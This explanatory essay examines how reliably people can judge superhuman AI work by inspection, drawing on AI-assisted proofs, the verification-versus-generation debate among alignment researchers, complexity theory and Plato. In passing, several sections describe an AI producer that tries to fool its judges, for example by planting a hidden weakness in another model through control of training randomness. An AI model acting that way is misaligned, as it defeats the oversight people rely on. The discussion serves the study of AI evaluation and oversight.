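# "I know it when I see it": judging superintelligent work by inspection, and how reliable that is

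## What it means to judge superior work by inspection

Judging work by inspection means looking at the work itself and deciding how good it is. Teachers do this with essays and editors do it with manuscripts. People now judge AI output this way too, and sometimes conclude that an AI system has done something no person could.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a system of polynomial equations has a polynomial inverse. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, worked through the counterexample to make it seem less miraculous, and thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported Tao's reading and concluded that AI "is genuinely entering superhuman territory in mathematics".

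A computer algebra program can confirm that the counterexample works, so checking it didn't require Tao's judgment. He judged what it took to find the counterexample, and the newsletter went further than he did by using the word "superhuman". Such judgments are hard to trust because, if the work really is better than anything people can do, the person judging it is less able than whoever or whatever made it.

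### Where the phrase comes from

Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, of showing an obscene film, Louis Malle's *Les Amants*. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the conviction, for several reasons. Justice Potter Stewart explained his vote in one paragraph. He read the Constitution as letting states punish only "hard-core pornography", declined to define that category, and admitted that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". But he wrote that he knew it when he saw it, and that this film did not qualify.

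Stewart claimed that he could recognise hard-core pornography but not define it. Two years later, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States*, he still called this class of material "distinct and easily identifiable". Some of his colleagues in the first case had doubts. Chief Justice Earl Warren asked who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity. Justice John Marshall Harlan thought that everything depended in the end on how the material happened to strike the judges or jurors. Harlan watched the same film as Stewart and voted to uphold the conviction, though partly because he gave the states more latitude than the others did.

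Superintelligence has a similar trouble with definitions. The usual one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) quotes it: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". How much is "greatly", and who measures? In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued over whether the word picks out anything at all. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, took a concept to be coherent if "we could recognize it if we saw it". His own candidate was a mind that stands to John von Neumann, in understanding and insight, as von Neumann stood to an average person. Pinker called this the "Potter-Stewart-pornography standard" and thought it a bad one for science, because it "combines the subjective with the hypothetical". Anyone can say that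 they would recognise a square circle. (Pinker had already granted that people could recognise a superintelligence if they ever met one. His main complaint was that they never would.)

jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes a friend of the writer who said that people will know AGI, or artificial general intelligence, when they see it, "like that court case about obscenity". After reviewing some 75 years of definitions, the article concludes the opposite, that some company will declare it has AGI and everyone will argue about whether it counts.

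In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) describe the view that we will "know an SI [superintelligence] when we see it" as "fraught with uncertainty". They point out that researchers disagree about how to define and measure human intelligence, and have no formal framework for deciding when an AI has exceeded it across most domains. Without milestones, people may not learn that a system could become superintelligent until it already has. They would rather test whether an AI can repeat a great discovery from the data that preceded it.

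The analogy with Stewart is also loose. He didn't need a film-maker's talent to recognise pornography, and his vote helped decide what the law would count as pornography, so there was little he could get wrong. But a mathematical proof is valid or invalid whatever its readers think. Where there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer or true quality that doesn't depend on the verdict, a judge can be confident and still be wrong.

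### Inspection and its four alternatives

The judge is the person or AI system that gives the verdict. In inspection, the judge has only the work, without an answer key, a formal procedure or a later result. Inspection differs from four other methods. A check is a procedure with fixed rules that settles whether the work is correct, such as running a program's tests. In an outcome test, the judge sees what happens when someone uses the work. In a contest, the producer competes against a rival under the same conditions, and the judge counts the wins. Trusting a track record means accepting the work because earlier work from the same source held up, which a judge can do without looking at the new work.

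In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen observes that many people settle for "eyeballing the results", which she thinks adds risk. She prefers to measure whether the AI accomplished its task, by a check or an outcome test. How far evaluators can follow that advice depends heavily on the task.

A grandmaster who studies a knight sacrifice in the middle of a chess game and calls it strong is judging it by inspection. A check can establish that the move is legal. If the move forces checkmate within a few moves, a program can also prove that by searching every reply, but most middlegame positions branch too widely for this. The outcome is the result of the game, which, as Huyen notes, is easier to evaluate than the strength of a single move. But the result depends on all the moves, and a player can sacrifice a knight foolishly on move 20 and still win on move 50. A contest of a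 thousand games between two programs that differ only in how readily they make such sacrifices removes much of this luck. Engines are ranked this way rather than by grandmasters' marks, as Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. A spectator who knows only that the move came from a program that has been beating grandmasters for years may accept it without examining it.

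The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument.

Inspecting a proof means reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines receiving a proof by post from a stranger and expects to study it line by line for hours before knowing whether its conclusions are true. That was hardly an option for the proof discussed in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Landymore (2026) reports there that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to 60,000 pages, and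 Alpöge himself remarked, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

The check took about a day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, contrasts this with the months that mathematicians usually need for a major proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for certifying the result:

- The formal statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis.
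- The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people have repeated this.
- Two independent tools confirm that the theorem at the end of the code is that same statement.
- Several proof checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports its results as a table of passes. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems depended only on three standard axioms, and one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. None of these checks required anyone to find the argument convincing. But experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement by reading it, so the verification still included a small amount of inspection, of one short statement instead of 17 million lines.

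The other methods are less useful for judging a proof. According to Yates, mathematicians have derived hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and a contradiction among them would have counted against the hypothesis. But true consequences can't show that a particular argument is valid. A contest can show which system solves more problems if someone marks the answers. Nature reported that the organisers of First Proof, a test of AI systems on mathematical problems, had 30 mathematicians vet the solutions in its second round, so that contest relied on inspection. As for track records, 凤凰网科技's *黎曼猜想同日迎来两份证明* (2026) reports Aaronson's observation that nobody had yet withdrawn an AI result verified in Lean. That is a good reason for confidence, even for people who haven't read the proof.

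Suppose a model writes a plan to halve a country's youth unemployment in five years without raising inflation. Economists can read the plan and say whether the reasoning seems sound. A check can confirm that the budget adds up, but not whether employers will hire. The outcome test takes five years, and even then unemployment may have fallen for some other reason. In Huyen's smaller example of the same problem, an online shop's sales rise after it installs a new recommendation system, but a promotion may have run in the same weeks. The shop can show the old and new systems to different customers and compare the results. A government could hold a kind of contest by trying rival plans in different regions, but it would be slow, and people and money move between regions. A track record would help if the model had written earlier plans and someone had managed to work out what they caused.

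Benrimoh and colleagues add that political problems may have more than one correct solution, and they limit the first phase of their test to mathematics and physics, where people can verify an answer. The unemployment plan is a hard-to-verify task. There is no practical way to check it and no outcome test that would give a result in time, so people have to judge it mostly by inspection.

### Correct, better, beyond human reach

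People inspect work to judge at least three different things: whether it is correct, whether it is better than a rival piece of work, and whether it is beyond human reach. A judge can get one of these right and another wrong.

Suppose a club player is choosing between a capture that safely wins a pawn and a quiet rook move that forces checkmate in three. The player correctly judges that the capture is sound but misses the checkmate, and so wrongly concludes that the capture is the better move. If the player then learns about the checkmate and says that only a computer could have seen it, that will probably be wrong too, since a grandmaster would find it in seconds.

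The three verdicts also differ for the Riemann proof, but less neatly. The check established that the proof is correct. Whether it is better than its rival, a draft by Alessandro Masullo, depends on what one wants from a proof. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Masullo had drafted a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis without using AI. *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026) reports that Masullo had started twelve years earlier, that his draft covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof, and that within eight hours someone had used AI to find errors in it. IANS (2026) reported Vakil as saying that Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof. Alpöge's proof is valid, but Masullo's draft claims a more general result in under 1,000 pages that people could read.

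De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so Alpöge's hardly counts as one. This seems too strong as a definition of proof, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, even if the proof gave them no insight. It is a reasonable standard for deciding which of two valid proofs a mathematician would prefer, but a Lean checker can't apply it.

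"Beyond human reach" can refer to the result, the time it took or the particular text, and the verdict is unclear unless the judge says which. Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment when they realised that AI "had overtaken humans" in mathematics. Masullo knew that his draft had gaps and had hoped to fix them in about another year. If he succeeds, a person was already close to the theorem, and it was wrong to call the theorem itself beyond human reach. Alpöge and Claude needed less than six weeks, and a person working alone may well be unable to match that speed. Calling work beyond human reach is also a claim about everything people could do if they tried for long enough, and the work itself contains little evidence about that.

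### Two kinds of error

A judge can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which is calling work superior when it isn't, and a false rejection, which is failing to see that work is superior or taking it for a mistake.

Manheim's examples of false rejection come from medicine. Suppose an AI system reports cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any. The doctors mark this as an error, and the system's score drops. A year later the patient has a cancer that doctors can diagnose, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will go back and compare the diagnosis with the system's report. In his other, worse case, the system recommends a treatment that would work better but that the textbooks advise against. The doctors refuse to use it, so there is never a result to show that the system was right.

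Wrongly rejecting good work is harder to discover than wrongly accepting bad work, because bad work that is accepted gets used and may fail in public. Rejecting good work usually discards the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

How often a judge's approval is correct depends on both error rates and on how rare superior work is. If 50 of 1,000 policy plans are better than anything people could write, a judge who recognises 80% of those 50 and mistakes 10% of the other 950 for superior plans will approve 40 plans rightly and 95 wrongly. Fewer than a third of the approvals are correct, even though the judge is right about at least 80% of each kind of plan. If the false acceptance rate were 1%, about four in five approvals would be correct.

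### Less capable at what?

The capability gap is how much better the producer of the work is at the task than the judge. Huyen compares the less able judge to a student who has to evaluate a teacher's solution. She writes that most people can tell when a first grader's sums are wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics.

AI systems can be better than people in some domains and worse in others, so they don't fit the comparison with a teacher who is better than the student at everything. A pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic and can do nothing else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses the word "savant" for any system that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes savant systems as falling far below human ability elsewhere. Pesce (2026), in *Relative Superintelligence*, argues that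 systems with "relative" superintelligence, meaning superhuman ability within some domain, already exist. General-purpose models have been uneven as well. The jasmi.news essay notes that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry". Even the full superintelligence in the 2021 paper's hypothetical diagram outdoes people in only 17 of 20 domains.

So the gap can change size or direction from one task to the next, or within a single piece of work. The model that wrote the unemployment plan may be far better than the labour minister at estimating how firms respond to a wage subsidy, but worse at predicting whether the unions will strike over it. The minister may then have good grounds for rejecting the plan without being able to follow its economics.

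## Why inspection appeals when answers are hard to check

Two arguments suggest that judging something like the unemployment plan by inspection is more reasonable than it sounds. The first is that no other method is available. The second is that recognising good work is much easier than producing it, so a judge who is less able than the producer can still reach the right verdict. People often make both arguments at once, but they are hard to combine, because the first applies when inspection is the only option and the best evidence for the second comes from tasks where it isn't.

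### When nothing else is left

The first argument works by elimination:

1. Some valuable tasks have no answer key, no result that arrives in time, and no standard of quality that anyone can write down.
2. A check requires a key or a written standard, and an outcome test requires a timely result.
3. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the work.
4. So somebody has to look at the work and judge it.

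In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a rough idea of where the first premise holds. He asks whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. That depends partly on whether people could tell good research from bad, so he divides research into three groups by how people evaluate it.

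In the easiest group, which he calls "number go up", the work gets a score. For example, the developers of a language model can measure how well it predicts internet text and see whether a new training method improves the score.

In normal science, the next case, biologists and physicists have to decide whether an experiment was well conducted, what its results mean and which experiment to run next. They can't answer these questions with a single number. Carlsmith still thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work, because they can test ideas against experiments and use mathematics and logic to verify many of the steps. He finds research harder to judge where scientists have less of this help. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and some disputes in theoretical physics concern ideas that make no testable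 predictions.

The last group is conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing until they come to a view, and never get to see the answer. Carlsmith believes this provides some signal and that philosophy and ethics have made progress. But he calls the human record here "pretty weak" compared with normal science, because disagreements are so widespread and last so long. He most fears evaluation will fail in this group. His examples from alignment research include safety cases, which are arguments that a particular AI system is safe to use. People don't want to test such an argument by using the system, because that could lead to disaster.

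An idea can stop being conceptual when a way to test it becomes available. General relativity began as a new way of thinking about gravity, but astronomers could compare its predictions with the orbit of Mercury. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if no such test is available by the time people need to judge it. By that standard, much of the unemployment plan is conceptual, even though it is full of numbers.

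In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks that have no written standard from tasks that are hard to judge. They call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to specify what makes the answer correct. Justice Stewart claimed to have this sort of ability. On other fuzzy tasks, which they call "hard to supervise", human judgement is systematically flawed. A majority vote among ten reviewers will remove most of their unrelated mistakes, but it will make a systematic mistake that all ten share look more certain.

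Their historical example is the luminiferous ether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas. This weakens the case for inspection. Carlsmith credits normal science with a good record, but some of that credit belongs to the experiments that corrected scientists' judgement, and without them the record might look more like philosophy's.

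The elimination is also less complete than it seems. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They have less of that evidence about an AI system, but they can get some, for instance by studying how the system behaves on tasks where they can verify its answers. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. For example, the minister could consider only unemployment plans that predict how many firms will claim the wage subsidy in the first six months.

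The third premise has a problem too, because one possible decision is not to use the work at all. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, is among the best-known defenders of relying on human evaluation, yet he wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people should discard a model's alignment research if they can't evaluate it rigorously. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do. A government can abandon a disappointing wage subsidy after a year. But if people wrongly accept an argument that an AI system is safe, they may deploy the system before anyone finds the error, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. So the argument by elimination can show that inspection is the only method left to people who insist on using the work, but not that inspection is any good.

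### Finding and checking

For that, defenders of inspection rely on the second argument. They argue that recognising good work is easier than producing it, so people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. They conclude that people can judge the work of a system more capable than themselves. Computer scientists have studied a precise claim related to the first premise for more than 50 years.

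A sudoku player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Checking a finished grid means looking through 27 groups of nine digits and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged. Finding the solution takes much longer. With 50 empty squares, there are 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, a 48-digit number. A good solver rules out nearly all of them without trying them, and a computer can solve a newspaper puzzle in a moment. But nobody knows a method that stays fast as the grids grow to 100 by 100, 400 by 400 and beyond.

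A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) gives sorting a list as an example. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check within a similar limit. If the problem is whether a given sudoku has a solution, the certificate is a correctly filled grid. Everything in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Computer scientists don't yet know whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them.

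Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, which they write as P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* on 28 November that the question was still open, though they quote Scott Aaronson's feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people had thought of VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

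The algebraic result concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. There are quick ways to compute the determinant by adding and multiplying. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, according to Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of the table's size. The result is about computing, so it doesn't directly bear on whether finding is harder than checking. The proof came as a 70-page paper with 73,000 lines of Lean. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that, as with the Riemann hypothesis, people still had to read the formal statement to make sure it was the intended one.

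Another AI proof from the autumn of 2026 fits the argument for inspection much better. An OpenAI model proved that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades. The proof was eight pages long, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green soon shortened it to five. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索* (2026) reports that an expert could read the proof in a few hours, and that the Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman thought the existence of such proofs strongly suggested that P ≠ NP.

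People missed this short argument for a surprisingly long time, but that is weak evidence about P and NP, which concern how effort grows across infinite families of problems. The case also shows that how hard something is to find depends on who is looking. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, joked that many unsolved problems turn out to be obvious, relative to AI.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would be little help in judging the unemployment plan, because every problem in NP has a check for its answers, and the plan needs inspection precisely because it has none. Claims that something is the best, or that a piece of work is superhuman, raise a further difficulty. Suppose a delivery company wants a route through 200 towns that is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Confirming that a route is the shortest possible means ruling out all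 the others, and no known kind of certificate always makes this quick.

### How far everyday experience supports it

The claim has informal support as well. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A team of engineers may take years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, and a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. (Whether it also keeps passwords safe is something the layperson can't see.)

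Wei doesn't think the asymmetry always holds. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

He also proposes a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, people or programs can check solutions within seconds and many at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank. The unemployment plan meets none of these conditions. If Wei is right, AI systems will tend to become superhuman first at tasks where people can check the work. On tasks that people can judge only by inspection, the capability gap between AI and people may stay smaller for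 longer, which helps the judge. But people will have less reason to trust the system's work on those tasks, because its training gave it less reliable feedback.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a bolder claim. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who had argued that people couldn't verify an AI system's most important proposals, including its contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought this didn't match experience in research and development, where he found verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Someone asked for examples, and he gave several:

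- It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one. In theoretical computer science even a mediocre researcher can recognise important new ideas before anyone has formalised them. Machine-learning papers are harder to judge from the text alone, but readers can inspect the code or wait for somebody to replicate the results.
- A customer can tell whether a programmer has done a good job by using the software, asking for explanations and requiring good tests.
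- Physicists can verify that quantum mechanics or general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented either theory. They can also assess what the Large Hadron Collider's results support more easily than they could design and build the collider.
- It is much easier to find out whether a graphics chip or a quantum computer is good than to build one, especially if one can run experiments on it.

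Christiano thinks the same holds for philosophy, futurism and ideas about alignment, particularly if the producer has to give a convincing justification. He concedes that other people's intuitions differ.

These examples support the claim that verifying is easier, but they give much less support to inspection. The customer runs the software, the engineer runs the chip and the physicist compares the theory with measurements, so each relies mostly on an outcome test or a check. The mediocre theorist who recognises a new idea is judging by inspection, but works in the same field as the idea's author and is probably not far behind. Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered expertise as a counterexample, because a novice may not know which questions to ask.

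Leike uses the principle to support a plan. If evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, AI systems can do most of the research and people can concentrate on evaluating it. He notes that watching sport would be pointless unless spectators could see who was playing well, and that buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies also have to assess their employees in much less time than the employees spend working.

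Some of these cases are less convincing than they look. Leike suggests that chess spectators can see who is ahead from the pieces and the position, but admits that positions can be hard to evaluate. A spectator who counts pieces will think a player who has just sacrificed a knight is losing. Smartphone buyers learn a lot from using the phone. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which buyers can't test without expensive laboratory equipment. He notes that low-quality products often flood such markets.

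Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours altogether. The reviewers, who were much like the authors, spent roughly 1% of the effort, and the committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers who share a prejudice will agree about the papers they misjudge.

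Leike acknowledges exceptions to the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising an encrypted one. He adds that evaluation may be much harder when the producer is trying to fool the judge. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in another AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. Leike also doubts that reading code is always easier than writing it if the reviewer can't safely run the code.

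Leike also argues that human researchers have the same problem. If alignment research weren't easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to hope that alignment research is easier to evaluate, but it isn't evidence that it is, and Leike accepts that his examples from other fields don't prove it.

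### The program that halts

John Wentworth's best-known objection comes from computer science. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. A program that prints a word and then stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Checking whether something has a property can therefore be harder than producing something that has it.

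Wentworth thinks that people get the intuition that verification is generally easier than generation from problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to verify. In his view, they can conclude only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

Several people replied that he was comparing unequal tasks. The producer writes one program they choose, while the verifier must handle every possible program. Anyone can see that a program that prints a word and stops will halt. His example would matter to a judge only if the producer could find a particular program, plan or proof that was harder to verify than to make.

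Christiano argued that a judge who receives something hard to evaluate can refuse it. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that is barely over six inches takes precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the buyer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. They can ask for a simpler program without working out whether this one will ever stop.

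The advice to accept only obviously good answers is sound when there are plenty of them. It reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and with superhuman work the good answers lost can outweigh the errors avoided. A chess player who accepts only the engine moves whose merit is obvious will be safe from bad suggestions, but will also give up the moves that make the engine stronger than people. If the minister sends back every plan that the ministry's economists can't follow, the ministry will end up with the best plan they can follow, which may be much worse than the best plan available.

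Another reply was that the producer should have to supply a proof. It is easy to make a number by multiplying two primes together, but if the number is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a quick way to confirm from the number alone that it is the product of exactly two primes. The person who made it can supply the factors. For 8,633, these are 89 and 97, and checking them takes one multiplication. Similarly, a programmer can attach a proof that a program halts, and the buyer can reject any program whose proof is too hard to check.

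One participant went further, arguing that if people may choose any valid system of proof for a problem, checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, because the checker could ignore the proof and run the producer's own method. That is correct, but it assumes that the checker has the producer's method and can run it. A person judging a more capable AI system usually can't. There is also no agreed system of proof for the unemployment plan.

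Christiano's most persuasive reply was that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because the reviewer has to examine all of it, while an attacker needs only one weak spot. Once someone points out a particular hole, it is usually easy to confirm. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, says the same about ordinary bugs, and hopes that AI critics will point them out. Christiano had looked at some results of a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look. He asked for examples of software with a flaw that was hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

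Wentworth responded that he wouldn't expect to notice such examples. If a flaw is very hard to confirm even after someone points it out, people will also struggle to confirm that it is an example of what Christiano was asking for. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that such flaws are rare. As indirect evidence that they exist, he suggested jury trials, which he considers notoriously unreliable. Jurors may be unable to tell who is right even after a lawyer points out the error in the other side's case. Another participant objected that juries can be unreliable for other reasons.

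He also thought that an adversary changes the problem, because the judge's method has to work on whatever the producer sends, and a producer who wants to deceive will look for work that fools the judge. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly objected to Leike's plan, arguing that rewarding research for impressing reviewers also rewards research that fools them. According to Wentworth, reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He argued that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud would be enough for delegating work to AI.

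Christiano also proposed studying flaws that people can eventually confirm, rather than waiting for one that nobody ever can. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and see how much expertise each requires. They can also work in fields with a ground truth. For example, if a reviewer can't follow an argument that some code is vulnerable, the person making the argument can settle it by breaking in.

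That seems the right way to settle the dispute for software, but it helps much less with conceptual work. If someone points out that the unions will strike over the wage subsidy, the plan's supporters can deny it, and nobody can demonstrate the flaw by breaking in, as they could with software. In philosophy and politics, disputes over whether something is a flaw last as long as any others. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest where people already have checks and outcome tests.

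Confirming a flaw is also different from confirming that there are none. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890. Once Heawood had pointed it out, others could see that he was right, as Christiano would expect. But for eleven years the proof had looked sound because no one knew of a flaw in it.

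### Easier, but easy enough?

One participant in these discussions agreed with Christiano that verification is much easier than generation, but did not agree that it is generally "easy enough". Verification can be much easier than generation and still be too hard for a particular judge.

Suppose, crudely, that ability could be measured on a single scale, and that a piece of work takes an ability of 100 to produce and 70 to judge. Judging it is easier than producing it, but a judge with an ability of 50 still can't do it. If judging always took 70% of the ability that producing takes, this judge could assess work somewhat better than their own, up to a level of about 71. Making the producer more capable wouldn't raise that limit. Leike describes the same problem in his talk. As AI progresses, it takes on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate doesn't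 rise with it.

The first claim implies the second only if the difficulty of judging levels off somewhere within the judge's reach, however hard the work was to produce. Sometimes it does. A completed nine-by-nine sudoku is equally easy to check whether it took five minutes or five hours to solve, and timing a graphics chip gets no harder as the chip gets more sophisticated. But a more sophisticated economic plan has more parts and more ways to go wrong, and the economists who read it have to consider all of them. When his audience asked about such cases, Leike said he didn't know whether people had a good system for telling what is good in economic policy.

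More time or more people can help a judge who is only slow. By Leike's estimates, reviewing a paper takes about 1% of the hours that writing it takes. At that rate, reviewing a million hours of work would take 10,000 hours, which is about five years for one person, or about a month for a team of 60 if they could divide the job. But more people may not make up for a lack of ability. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. He suggests that human string theorists might be in the same position if the string theory were superhuman.

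"Easier" is also ambiguous when the producer and the judge are so unequal. Checking a proof may be easier than finding it for any one person or AI system, but checking it may still be harder for the person than finding it was for the system. Levent Alpöge and Claude needed less than six weeks for their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who read the 60,000-page prose version at a page an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would take 30 years to finish.

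The optimists mostly make their case for work that isn't superhuman. Carlsmith asks whether people can evaluate alignment research at the level of top human experts, and says this seems substantially easier than evaluating superhuman research. Leike, whose goal has been similar, expects in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because it will be working in their own field. He doesn't expect this to last. His team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to help people supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks, he writes, improving the models will feel like trying to raise the score on a test that nobody can inspect or entirely rely on.

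## The argument that it takes an expert to recognise an expert

Suppose that, under the unemployment plan, the wage subsidy shrinks gradually over two years instead of ending on a fixed date. The minister crosses this out as waste because it costs more. But if employers tend to dismiss subsidised workers on the day the money stops, the gradual ending may be the best idea in the plan. The minister would have fully understood the proposal but missed its value because they didn't know how employers behave.

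Philosophers have long drawn a general conclusion from cases like this:

1. Superior work is superior because of certain features.
2. Judging it by inspection means noticing those features and weighing how much they matter.
3. Noticing and weighing them takes knowledge that a weaker judge lacks.
4. So a weaker judge can't reliably recognise superior work by inspection.

Someone can accept all of this and still agree with Christiano that verifying is easier than generating.

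### The doctor and the quack

The argument is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", the knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know. Socrates sees why people would want such knowledge, and imagines a state whose citizens can always tell who knows what, give every job to someone who understands it, and so live "without error" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation).

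He then asks how a temperate man would tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Doctors know about health and disease, so the examiner has to find out whether what this doctor says about them is true and whether the treatment is right. Nobody can do either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can examine a doctor, and that craftsmen can recognise only others in their own craft. (Plato seems to be teasing Critias, who earlier passed Socrates off as someone who could cure Charmides' headache.)

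Socrates considers what the doctor says and does, but not what happens to the patients. An Athenian who knew no medicine could still notice that one doctor's patients usually recovered and another's usually died. He would need to see many patients to be sure, since some people recover whatever their doctor does. But Socrates could accept this outcome test and still be right that nobody without medical knowledge can judge the treatment by examining it.

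In the *Meno*, Plato raises a similar problem about answers. Meno has made many speeches about virtue and thought them very good, but after talking to Socrates he can't even say what virtue is. Socrates doesn't know either and proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would know he had found it if he came across it.

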